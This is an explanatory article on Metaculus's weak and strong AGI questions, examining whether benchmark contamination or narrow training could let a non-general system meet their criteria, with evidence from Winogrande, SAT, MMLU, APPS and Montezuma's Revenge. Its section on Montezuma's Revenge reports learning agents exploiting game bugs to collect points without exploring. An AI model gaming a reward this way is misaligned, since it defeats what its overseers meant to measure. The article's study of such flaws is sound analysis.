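# Training-data exposure and narrow optimization as objections to Metaculus's AGI questions

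## What do the two Metaculus questions ask, and what is the objection?

Metaculus is a public forecasting website, founded in 2015, where anyone can register and estimate the chances of future events. Two of its questions are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is a loose term for AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Question 3479, the weak question, reads "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" Question 5121, the strong question, has the same wording without "weakly". Writers on AI often cite the two forecasts as the forecasting community's estimate of when AGI will arrive. However, both questions are decided by short lists of tests, and critics argue that a system could pass without being general, either because its training data included the test material or because its developers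 had prepared it specifically for those tests.

### How a date question works

Metaculus users don't bet money on their forecasts. *Less Noise, More Truth*, the company's account of its method, distinguishes the site from prediction markets such as Kalshi: users submit probabilities, give their reasons in the comments, and earn scores meant to reward them for reporting what they really believe. Metaculus scores forecasts when it judges that a question's written conditions, called the resolution criteria, have been met. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has to base the forecast on those criteria, even if the question's headline suggests something different.

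On a date question, each forecaster assigns probabilities across a range of dates instead of naming one. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a community prediction, based on a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The community puts a 25% chance on the event happening before the lower quartile date, 50% before the median and 75% before the upper quartile. A 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 19 April 2027, with quartiles of 9 January 2026 and 5 June 2030, and 2.3% of the probability beyond the year 2200, where the scale ends. Reporting such a forecast as "weak AGI in April 2027" leaves out the chance that it arrives decades later.

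### The weak question

The author, listed only as Anthony (presumably Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of Metaculus), opened the weak question on 18 January 2020. It closes in 2200 unless it resolves sooner. He said he posed it because experts disagreed. In one survey he cited, half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. He hoped forecasters could narrow the range.

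For that he needed an operationalization, which replaces a vague idea with conditions that someone can check. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces his text as it stood in March 2023. The AI must be "a single unified software system" that meets four criteria, each of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human by conversing with it, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a competition for conversational programs, and its silver prize was for a text-only test.
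- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande dataset, on which people also score 90% or more. The items turn on an ambiguous reference. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It has to work from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, a limit that Metaculus later deleted. Developers may train it on other mathematics problems if these are arguably distinct from SAT exams.
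- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The game has long been awkward for learning programs because a player must do many things right before scoring any points.

Copies of this list on forums sometimes leave out the Winogrande line, so a reader can come across a version with only three criteria.

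Two of the four items limit preparation as well as setting a score. The SAT item caps the number of exams the system can train on, and the game item caps its hours of play. Anthony evidently foresaw some version of the objection, but he set no comparable limit for Winogrande or the Turing test.

### The strong question

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, published the strong question in August 2020. *Barnettian AGI*, part of a catalogue of proposed AGI definitions, takes one definition from each question and credits them to Anthony and to Barnett. (Barnett has since called his own operationalization out of date and written a replacement.) The full text survives in a mirror on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, under the title Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Barnett set the human yardstick higher than Anthony did. His tasks need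 only be "completable by at least some humans":

- The system reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask hard questions and do their best to expose the machine. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.
- Equipped with suitable robotic hardware and given instructions that a human could read, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. Again one demonstration is enough.
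- It scores at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in the question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues known as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to physics. Metaculus later changed this threshold.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, by "top-1 strict accuracy". The system gets one attempt at each problem, with no picking of the best of several, and its program must pass every test case.

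The strong question is harder in almost every respect, and its robotics requirement means that software alone can't satisfy it. But Barnett's criteria have no equivalent of Anthony's limits on preparation, the ten-exam rule and the 100 hours.

### One system, and who decides

Both authors added a unified-system clause, which requires one integrated system to pass every test. The clause is meant to exclude anything "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks", such as a bundle of specialist programs behind a common menu. As a sign of integration, the weak question's system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd item, and to report its progress and name objects while playing a video game. The strong question's version replaces the game with the model car. Each author noted that he wanted "a single system applicable to many problems" and did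 not mean this as a further test of introspection.

The clause covers how the parts of a system fit together. It has no explicit rule about what developers train the system on, and people dispute whether "unified" excludes a single network trained for exactly the listed tasks.

The two questions have slightly different resolution rules, which summaries tend to blend. Under its March 2023 text, the weak question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. A panel of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses votes only if people contest whether a system qualifies. Barnett's strong question has the same two routes plus a third, a majority vote of a special committee with the same make-up, and it resolves by whichever comes first. This committee can settle the question without any prior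 dispute.

Under the second route, developers can resolve either question without anyone outside the company running the tests. They also know what was in the training data, and outsiders would mostly have to take their word for it.

For both questions, the resolution date is the first day on which someone publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgment that it qualifies comes much later.

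### The change of title

Metaculus added "weakly general" to the weak question's title after the question was first published, and the new title was in place by March 2023. An old web address for the question still contains "artificial general intelligence", and early copies of the text define "an artificial general intelligence" where later ones define an "AI system". The strong question's address also still contains "artificial general intelligence", although its title now uses "general AI".

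Readers were already objecting to the old wording in 2020, while Barnett was still taking comments on a draft of his question. They pointed out that Anthony's criteria were a long way from what most people mean by AGI, and wondered how many forecasters had read the fine print. One writer who had cited the forecast as a date for fully general AI conceded that he had not read the criteria carefully enough. His critic mostly blamed the platform and the forecasting community, who he thought should have made the headline match the specification. One defender replied that regular Metaculus users habitually check where a question's criteria depart from its intent. The same defender thought that without the Montezuma's Revenge item, the question would be far from AGI.

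The new title addressed the complaint with a more modest claim, but the four test criteria are the same in copies from before and after the change.

### Status and forecasts

Neither question had resolved on the latest page for each. The newest page, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, dates from after 10 November 2026 and gives a median of 15 April 2030 for the strong question. The latest figures for the weak question come from a slightly older listing, most likely from October 2026, which gives a median of 3 September 2027 and quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. That listing gives the strong question a median of 8 November 2030 and quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036.

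If the October date is right, the weak question's lower-quartile date had already passed while the question was still open. This is consistent with the backdating rule, since forecasters may have thought there was a fair chance that an already announced system would later be found to qualify. Old forecasts that nobody had updated would produce the same effect, and the two explanations can't be told apart from the listing.

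The weak question's median has moved both later and earlier. It was 11 December 2026 when the question had 1,554 forecasters, 17 October 2027 by late October 2025, and 23 June 2028 in early 2026. That is a delay of a year and a half over a period in which AI systems were improving quickly. The median then moved more than nine months earlier. The strong question's median moved much more steadily, from June 2033 in late October 2025 to the spring of 2030 about a year later. Forecasters on the weak question may be waiting less for the abilities than for someone to run this particular set of tests and announce the result, though the medians alone cannot confirm that.

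### The objection

Anyone who treats a resolved question as news that general AI exists is inferring that a unified system has generality because it passed the listed tests. Generality means the ability to handle many kinds of task, including ones the system was not prepared for.

This inference is fairly safe for people. A student who scores 600 in SAT mathematics, chats normally and finds her way through an unfamiliar video game can almost certainly also plan a journey or learn to use a till, because these abilities tend to occur together in humans. Whether the inference holds for a machine depends on how the machine acquired the abilities being tested. Critics point to two ways a system could pass and still lack the other abilities.

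Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A language model trained on much of the public web may well have seen test questions along with their answers. Its score could then reflect memory, in which case it would not show that the model has the skill the test is supposed to measure, let alone generality.

Narrow optimization means training or engineering a system for the listed tests in ways that do not improve it on other tasks. The resulting skill can be genuine, in that the system might solve entirely new SAT problems, yet the system might be useless for any task not on the list.

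The distinction affects which remedy works. A held-out test, whose items are kept hidden from developers and out of the training data, protects against contamination but much less against narrow optimization. A developer can still write thousands of new problems in the style of the hidden ones and train on those.

Bayes' rule shows how much is at stake. Let G stand for "the system is general" and R for "the system meets the criteria". Then

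P(G | R) = P(R | G) P(G) / [P(R | G) P(G) + P(R | not G) P(not G)].

The objection concerns P(R | not G), the probability that a system without generality meets the criteria anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at 50% on G and thinks a general system would have a 90% chance of meeting the criteria. If a non-general system would have a 5% chance, resolution raises the reader's confidence in G to about 95%. If it would have a 30% chance, resolution raises that confidence only to 75%. Critics can therefore make the objection without showing that any laboratory has cheated or plans to. It is enough if a non-general system can meet the criteria and is not much harder to build than a general one. Defenders reply that a single non-general system is unlikely to pass four such different tests.

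Forecasters have bet on a related doubt in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on whether its creator will think the system that resolves the strong question falls short of AGI. The creator worried that a rigid model unable to develop new capabilities for itself might still count. The market stood at 76%, but it had seven traders, used play money and depended on one person's judgment, so it is evidence that the doubt exists and very little more.

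The tests are exposed in different ways. Winogrande items and old SAT papers are fixed texts that anyone can copy, so the natural worry is contamination. Montezuma's Revenge is a single game with the same 24 rooms every time, so a developer could train a system specifically to beat it.

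## Can exposure to test material satisfy the Winogrande and SAT criteria?

Exposure to test material can push a model over a fixed pass mark only if the model has seen enough of the test and would have come fairly close without that exposure. Researchers have found little exposure to Winogrande in the training sets they could search. Language models passed the required SAT score years ago by a margin that exposure doesn't explain.

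### The design of Winogrande

In one Winogrande item, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, "so ___ had less time to get ready for school". The model has to fill the blank with one of the two names. Changing "less" to "more" changes the answer from Robert to Samuel, so knowing which words usually occur together shouldn't help.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) created WinoGrande to replace the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems written by experts. Language models had already scored about 90% on a variant of the challenge, and the researchers suspected that accidental cues partly explained this. For example, if an item says that lions eat zebras because "they" are predators, a model can pick the lions just because "lions" and "predators" often appear together.

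Paid crowd workers wrote about 77,000 new questions in pairs, and other workers checked them. About 53,000 survived. The team then filtered these with an algorithm called AfLite:

1. They trained RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on 6,000 of the questions and discarded those questions. They used the trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
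2. They trained 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a random 10,000 embeddings, and had each one predict the answers to the questions left out of its training.
3. If at least 75% of the predictions for a question were right, they treated the question as suspect. A linear classifier is too crude to work out who overslept, so it was probably picking up a statistical giveaway.
4. They deleted the 500 most predictable suspects and repeated the process until a round produced fewer than 500.

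In one pair of sentences that AfLite flagged, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. The positive word refers to the thing he likes, so a model can match the two without understanding the scene.

The filtering left 12,282 questions: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for the final test. The majority answer of three workers was correct on 94.0% of the test questions. The best model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which AfLite had rejected. When trained on 800, it scored 59%. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that models of that type would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people.

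*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that models soon reached human-level scores on Winogrande, and that many of the dataset's filtered items don't meet the definition of a Winograd schema.

AfLite removes cues, but it can't stop a model from memorizing items. The dataset's creators protected against this by keeping the answers to the 1,767 test items private. Researchers therefore usually report scores on the validation items, whose answers are public. Metaculus's criterion doesn't specify which items a system must answer, and it also accepts a comparable dataset on which people score at least 90%.

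### What contamination studies found

Researchers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for long stretches of text that match test items, then rescoring the model on the items with no match. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports this check for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The paper marks GPT-3's result on the original Winograd problems with an asterisk because of possible contamination, although removing the suspect items lowered the score only slightly.

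OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's Winogrande score as 87.5%, 2.5 points below Metaculus's threshold. OpenAI found matches in the training data for about 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 items.

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) tested for memorization by rewording the items. A model that understands a sentence should do about as well when the same information comes in a different order, while a model that has memorized the sentence may not. The researchers used five language models to rewrite all 1,267 validation items so that the blank came last. They picked the best version of each by hand, corrected 433 of them, and dropped 82 items because the originals were faulty. They also reworded 100 items from the private test set, which they labeled themselves, and 100 from the original Winograd challenge.

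Every model they tested did worse on the reworded validation items. The table gives accuracy before and after rewording for four of them.

| Model | Winogrande validation | Winogrande test (sample) | Original Winograd (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% → 70% | 79% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% → 68% | 73% → 64% | 86% → 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% → 58% | 71% → 52% | 82% → 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% → 52% | 61% → 60% | 79% → 49% |

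This could look like memorization, and for the original Winograd problems it may be. Earlier researchers found 58.2% of them in RedPajama, a large public training set, and about 30% in another, The Pile. The falls in the last column are also the largest.

But memorization explains little of the drop on Winogrande. Gevers and colleagues found no validation items in The Pile, the training data for the Pythia models, yet Pythia 12B still lost 11 points. They found 22 of the 1,267 items (1.7%) in RedPajama, an open reproduction of the first Llama models' training data, mostly in academic papers that quoted them as examples. Those Llama models did not score significantly better on the 22 items than on the rest. Rewording also lowered all but one model's score on the sample from the private test set, whose answers the models are unlikely to have seen.

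Part of the drop may come from the scoring method. For the original items, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the rest of the sentence after each name. For the reworded items, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the names themselves. The scoring changed along with the wording, and Gevers and colleagues suggest that the new scoring could account for the drop. Some rewrites were also poor; all three annotators accepted only 85 of the 100 checked.

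The study still casts doubt on what a Winogrande score measures, because a robust skill shouldn't depend so much on word order or scoring. But these models are much weaker than current ones, and developers of newer models rarely publish their training data. Test items could also enter later in training, where a search of the web text would miss them.

### How much exposure would it take?

A simple formula shows when contamination matters. Let c be the share of test items that a model has seen, a its accuracy on unseen items, and m its accuracy on seen ones. Then

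score = (1 − c)a + cm.

Suppose a model has seen 40% of the test items, and answers 98% of those and 85% of the rest correctly. Its overall score is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.902, which exceeds the 90% threshold even though its accuracy on new items is five points below it. In this case the objection is correct, and a resolver who looked only at the overall score would make a mistake.

That example needs heavy exposure, though. Solving the formula for the smallest share that reaches 90% gives

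c = (0.90 − a) / (m − a),

which is 38% for this model. If GPT-4's 87.5% were its accuracy on unseen items and it got every seen item right, it would have to have seen 20% of the test. The searches described above found between zero and 1.7%. At 1.7%, even perfect recall can only rescue a model whose accuracy on unseen items is already at least 89.8%.

Exposure can't change the result for a model that already clears the bar on unseen items. If a = 0.92 and the model does at least as well on seen items as on unseen ones, its score is at least 0.92 for any value of c. Removing all the seen items from the test would make the score exactly 0.92, which also passes.

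Evidence that a model has seen some Winogrande items doesn't invalidate its pass. Critics and defenders both need evidence about whether it scores above 90% on items it hasn't seen. Neither can rely completely on text matching to identify those items, because a search that misses reworded copies will count some seen items as unseen and make the score look too high.

### SAT mathematics

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics in 2023, around the 89th percentile and well above the weak question's threshold of about 600. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 590.

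OpenAI said it did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams. It also rescored each exam without the questions it found in the training data and reported the lower of the two results. On the multiple-choice part of the SAT mathematics exam, 6.90% of the questions were in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 got 100% of those right, 87.04% of the others, and 87.93% overall, so exposure added less than one percentage point. These percentages are consistent with 58 questions, four of them in the training data.

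The result still didn't strictly meet the criterion. OpenAI supplied images only for questions that needed them, but Metaculus requires the system to work from images of the exam pages. At the time, the question also had a condition that outsiders couldn't check.

### The ten-exam limit

The weak AGI question still allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data on 25 March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), one reader asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI when GPT-4 seemed to have reached it. Another pasted the full criteria in reply, including the SAT limit.

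Forecasters objected that no leading model was likely to comply. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* thought that every current language model probably had SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and that nobody would remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". In another discussion, probably from 2024, a forecaster said that laboratories would not want to disclose their training data. OpenAI had already declined to describe how it put together GPT-4's dataset.

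Metaculus deleted the limit sometime between that discussion and March 2026, when a copy of the criteria included the requirement to use page images but no limit on exams. Metaculus doesn't seem to have announced a reason. Based on the objections, a possible reason is that the question could have stayed open indefinitely while models far exceeded the required score, because no laboratory could or would show that it had kept to the limit.

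Since the deletion, anyone can check the criterion by giving a system an exam and marking the answers, without having to trust a company's account of its training data. But the deletion also removed the weak question's only explicit rule against contamination, so a developer may now train on every released SAT exam, including the one used for the test. One critic asked why the criterion uses exams from 2015 to 2020, since models have very likely seen most of them.

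The limit that Metaculus removed was a poor safeguard. It allowed a model trained on nine exams, even if one of them was the test exam, but excluded a model trained on fifty even if it was tested on a completely new one. Requiring a held-out exam would have addressed contamination directly, and a resolver could check compliance by commissioning new questions in the same style.

### MMLU and APPS

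The strong question has similar exposure problems, since MMLU and APPS are also fixed, public question sets. In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) listed criteria that still included a minimum of 75% on every MMLU task. By 26 February 2026, Metaculus had dropped that minimum and kept only the 90% average.

This makes the criterion a weaker test of breadth. A system could now score 95% in 50 of the 57 subjects and only 55% in the other seven and still average just over 90%. The old rule would have failed it in those seven subjects. The weak subjects are arguably more informative than the average for a question about general AI.

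The two tests also differ in how much contamination could help. Ånestrand cited an MMLU score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. If it scored 88.7% on unseen questions and got every seen question right, it would need to have seen only about 12% of the test to reach 90%. On APPS, he cited 22% for GPT-4 and guessed that o3, a newer model, would exceed 50%. Under the same assumptions, a model at 50% would need to have seen 80% of the problems to reach 90%. He also noted that developers hadn't tested most of the best models on either set, so outsiders had little evidence of how those models would score.

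### Results on unpublished problems

The best evidence against the contamination objection comes from problems whose answers weren't available to copy. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent that could write and run code, solved 49 with web search and 46 without. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 in both conditions. The researchers ran each test once, so small differences in score mean little.

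Memorization still played some part. Chandra and colleagues think the models have memorized much of the physics literature, because most lost little accuracy without web search. Many of the problems adapt a calculation from a published paper. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the researchers can't rule out that answers leaked.

But a model can know a published formula without knowing the answer. One problem requires redoing, in four dimensions, a calculation that a published paper did for a five-dimensional spacetime. With web access, two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got it wrong, while Astra solved it. In several other cases, Astra's answer differed from the reference solution, and the experts then found mistakes in their own work. A model repeating leaked solutions would have reproduced those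 mistakes.

Results in mathematics support the same conclusion. In 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI's model worked without tools or internet access. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) cautions that only one of that year's problems was hard by olympiad standards, which limits what the result showed about the most advanced mathematics. But even the easier olympiad problems are far harder than those on the SAT. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right in the second round of a test called First Proof. AI agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes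 Millennium Prize problem, whose solution could not have been in any training set because nobody had found it.

A model that can do this work almost certainly doesn't need to have seen an SAT exam to score 600 on it. Contamination is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a current frontier model's pass on the SAT criterion, even though the criterion no longer limits contamination. A pass on an old exam wouldn't by itself show that the model could have passed without seeing it, since a much weaker model could have memorized the same exam.

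The physics and mathematics results are weaker evidence about Winogrande, which tests everyday knowledge such as who has less time after oversleeping. Current models may well score above 90% on unseen items, but the contamination studies above only cover older models. A resolver could test this by having people write 500 new items and check that human accuracy is at least 90%, then running a current model on them. If the model's true accuracy were 93%, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points. The new items could count because Metaculus allows a comparable dataset.

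## Could a system trained for the listed tasks pass without being general?

Developers could pass the weak question without leaked test items by training a system for exactly the tasks it lists. Whether such a system would count depends mostly on two requirements, the unified-system clause and Montezuma's Revenge. A trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited both as reasons for betting against it.

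### The exchange between fergusq and Greg Colbourn

In January 2026, two users of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over what the clause excludes. Greg_Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026) had cited AGI forecasts to support an urgent global pause on AGI development. A commenter, fergusq, replied that most of the weak question's criteria are narrow tasks, so passing them is no reason to expect a system to be good at anything else. The commenter argued that training a model for a few specific tasks is much easier than building AGI, so a system that met the criteria would probably not be AGI, and added that a laboratory might even build such a system for the publicity.

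In a footnote, fergusq pointed out a gap in the game criterion. Developers could train a model on very similar games and then train it further on Montezuma's Revenge itself for less than 100 hours.

Colbourn answered that the point of having four very different tests was that one unified system had to pass them all. He took this to mean a system "not specifically trained for only those tasks", which would have to be general enough to do many others.

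But fergusq replied that the criteria contain no such condition. Developers could train a single neural network on the four tasks, and it might do all of them well but little else. Colbourn then quoted the end of the clause, which specifies "a single system applicable to many problems".

According to fergusq, a single network already met that description. Someone could fine-tune GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, on SAT mathematics, Winogrande and Montezuma's Revenge. The same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) would handle every task, so the system wouldn't be cobbled together from separate parts. The model could still explain its answers, as the clause requires. If forecasters disagreed about the clause's meaning, fergusq added, their combined forecast couldn't support anyone's argument.

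"Ok, I take your point," Colbourn wrote the next day. He added that nobody seemed to be building such a system, although it already looked possible.

### Which readings does the wording allow?

fergusq is right about the letter of the clause, since one network trained on four tasks is not a bundle of specialist programs.

Colbourn's reading has some support too. "Many problems" presumably means more than the ones on the list, or the phrase would add little. A panel could reasonably cite it to reject a network that was useless for anything not listed. However, the clause doesn't name any further problem the system must solve, so the panel would have to rely on the author's evident intention.

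The fine-tuned GPT-5 is harder to exclude than a purely narrow network because it could probably still write code and summarize documents, though perhaps less well than before. It would apply to many problems, so it would pass on Colbourn's reading too.

For the same reason, it is a weaker example of a system without generality. Current models don't need special training to reach the SAT score, and they probably don't need it for Winogrande. Fine-tuning would mainly teach the model to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game. The result would still be a broadly capable language model, so the objection would apply mostly to the game criterion.

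The line between one system and several is also less clear than fergusq suggests. A developer can attach a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and switch it on only for the game. A language model can write and run a separate program that searches for a route through the rooms. It is unclear from the clause whether either setup counts as one system.

### Why is Montezuma's Revenge hard?

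Most programs that learn Atari games use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and repeat the ones that lead to rewards. This works well when even random play earns a reward fairly often, but random play almost never earns one in Montezuma's Revenge.

*Mind-Studio* (2026) divides the opening of Montezuma's Revenge into eight stages that a player must complete in order, including climbing a ladder, crossing a rope, taking a key and returning to a door. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a player pressing random buttons finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Even with perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, an early reinforcement-learning program that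 did well on many other Atari games, still scored zero after 200 million frames.

A second difficulty is that the player has to save keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to carry two keys past easier doors that would have given points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely did this, because it gained too little from saving the keys.

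Metaculus's criterion requires visiting all 24 rooms of the level, but a player can finish after visiting only 15, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). A video of an AI system reaching the second level would therefore not settle the question.

### How much play did specialized agents need?

Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so the limit of 100 hours is

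100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames.

Learning programs usually choose an action every fourth frame, which gives them 5.4 million decisions. The table compares this limit with the amount of play several specialized agents used.

| Agent | Result | Game frames | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No points | 200 million | 9 |
| Random network distillation | All 24 rooms, in one run | 1.6 billion | 74 |
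| Go-Explore without game knowledge (search only) | First level, in 57 of 100 runs | 640 million on average | 30 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge (search only) | First level, in every run | 57.6 million on average | 2.7 |
| Agent57 | Above the human benchmark score | 90 billion | 4,167 |

Random network distillation, a method from Burda and colleagues, rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar places. A network with fixed random weights converts each screen into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The agent receives a bonus equal to the prediction error, which is larger for screens unlike those the second network has trained on. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. The run that found all of them used the equivalent of about 7,400 hours of play.

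The program in *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) keeps an archive of the places it has reached in the game. It picks one, restores a saved copy of the game at that point, and presses random buttons to explore from there. In one version, the researchers also wrote code to read the room number, the character's position and the keys from the screen, which cut the search needed for the first level from 640 million frames to 57.6 million.

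That search produces only a recorded sequence of button presses, which fails as soon as the game's timing changes. Ecoffet and colleagues needed a second phase, averaging more than 4 billion frames in both versions, to train a network that could play reliably. Restoring saved games also goes beyond the "standard controls" in Metaculus's criterion, since a console player has no button for doing so. Replaying the moves to return to each place instead would have taken at least ten times as many simulated steps.

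A later test came closer to the limit. In *TopoExplore* (2026), Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 42 million frames. That is about twice the limit if the count is in game frames, and about eight times the limit if it is in decisions that each last four game frames. These figures again cover only the search.

Google DeepMind's Agent57 used far more play than the limit allows. *Agent57* (2020) describes it as outperforming the human benchmark on Atari games, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its scores after 90 billion frames, or more than 47 years of continuous play. The newer agent in the 2022 study has results at 200 million frames, which is still nine times the limit. Researchers trained both agents separately on each game, so neither is a single network that can play every game.

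In AI Impacts' *Atari early*, Katja Grace judged that Agent57 was probably enough to settle a 2016 survey question on when AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games. That was fair for a question about Atari, but Agent57 could only play Atari games, so its result shows how far a purely narrow approach can get on this kind of test.

Anthony was wise to count rooms instead of points, because agents have found ways to score without exploring. In 51 of the 57 Go-Explore runs that solved the first level without game knowledge, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that let the character stay in the treasure room collecting gems. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another bug, which lets an agent trade a key for points, fetch the key again and repeat this forever.

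The scores give some support to Colbourn's last reply. In 2021, the median forecast on Metaculus's *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) was 1.08 million points for the best score by February 2023 without game-specific knowledge. The question resolved at 43,791, almost exactly the average of 43,763 that Ecoffet and colleagues had reported in 2019. Researchers may have found further progress difficult, but they may also have lost interest, since programs with game knowledge had already beaten the human record. Either way, researchers were not competing to optimize for this game. That could change if a company thought it could get publicity by settling the Metaculus question.

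### Pausing, walkthroughs and earlier practice

Language models that can see a screen and press buttons don't need to start from random play, because they already know about keys, ladders and skulls, and a good deal about video games. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post on an early OpenAI agent that operated a web browser, argues that such systems already met the original intent of the game criterion, although they couldn't yet play the real game.

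The evidence in *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* is thin. The blogger had another AI model write a simple platform game, adapted so that Operator could recognize the objects in it. Operator worked out how to use a grappling tool but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see itself moving up. It finished only after the blogger told it to keep pressing the button. The adapted game also removed much of the difficulty of seeing and moving, which the Metaculus criterion includes.

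Newer models can do much more, but they still respond too slowly for many action games. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal with a modified tool that froze the game while the model generated its next moves, then ran them in real time. Joey Krug, a co-founder of the prediction market Augur, also paused the game when he had Astra play Montezuma's Revenge in September 2026, and he had doubts about Metaculus's detailed criteria.

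The criterion probably allows a system to pause the game. Metaculus asks for "the equivalent of" less than 100 hours of real-time play, which most naturally limits how much of the game a system experiences. Go-Explore's search for the first level took about 11 hours on one computer but covered nearly 3,000 hours of play, which is the relevant figure. The standard Atari research software also waits for an agent to choose each action, so a ban on pausing would exclude most published results. A stricter resolver could insist that "real-time" means at the game's normal speed. Pausing makes the game easier, because a person has to time jumps over a rolling skull without stopping to think.

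Published walkthroughs are a more serious problem. The phrase "visual inputs" seems to restrict what a system receives while it plays, ruling out direct access to the game's memory, for example, but it doesn't clearly restrict what the system read beforehand. A walkthrough can reveal which keys to save and where the rooms are, so a model that has memorized one doesn't have to work out the part of the game that random network distillation failed at. It would still have to control the character well enough to follow the route. A resolver could accept this as playing the game, but it would be poor evidence that the system can explore.

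Earlier play of Montezuma's Revenge should count toward the 100 hours. Otherwise a developer could train a system on the game for 10,000 hours, restart the count, and report that it learned the game in a few hours. Whether recordings of other players should count is less clear, since watching isn't literally playing. But Burda and colleagues treat expert demonstrations as an aid to exploration, and a system trained on thousands of hours of recordings has had a lot of that help.

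The wording allows practice on similar games, as fergusq argued. Banning it completely would be odd, because people also learn new games by drawing on old ones, and using past experience in a new situation is much of what generality means. Whether the practice is fair depends on how similar the games are. Practice on hundreds of copies of Montezuma's Revenge with slightly different rooms would be narrow optimization, even if the system had never seen the original, but Metaculus's criterion doesn't distinguish this from practice on a wide range of games, which would be fair preparation.

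A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), sets a much tighter limit by requiring the system to learn the game in under 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames. The shorter limit rules out slow trial and error but makes earlier practice and memorized walkthroughs even more valuable.

### Skill, generality and unfamiliar games

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Developers can make a system highly skilled at a task by giving it enough practice or by building knowledge of the task into it. A high score is therefore weak evidence of generality unless one also knows how much preparation went into it.

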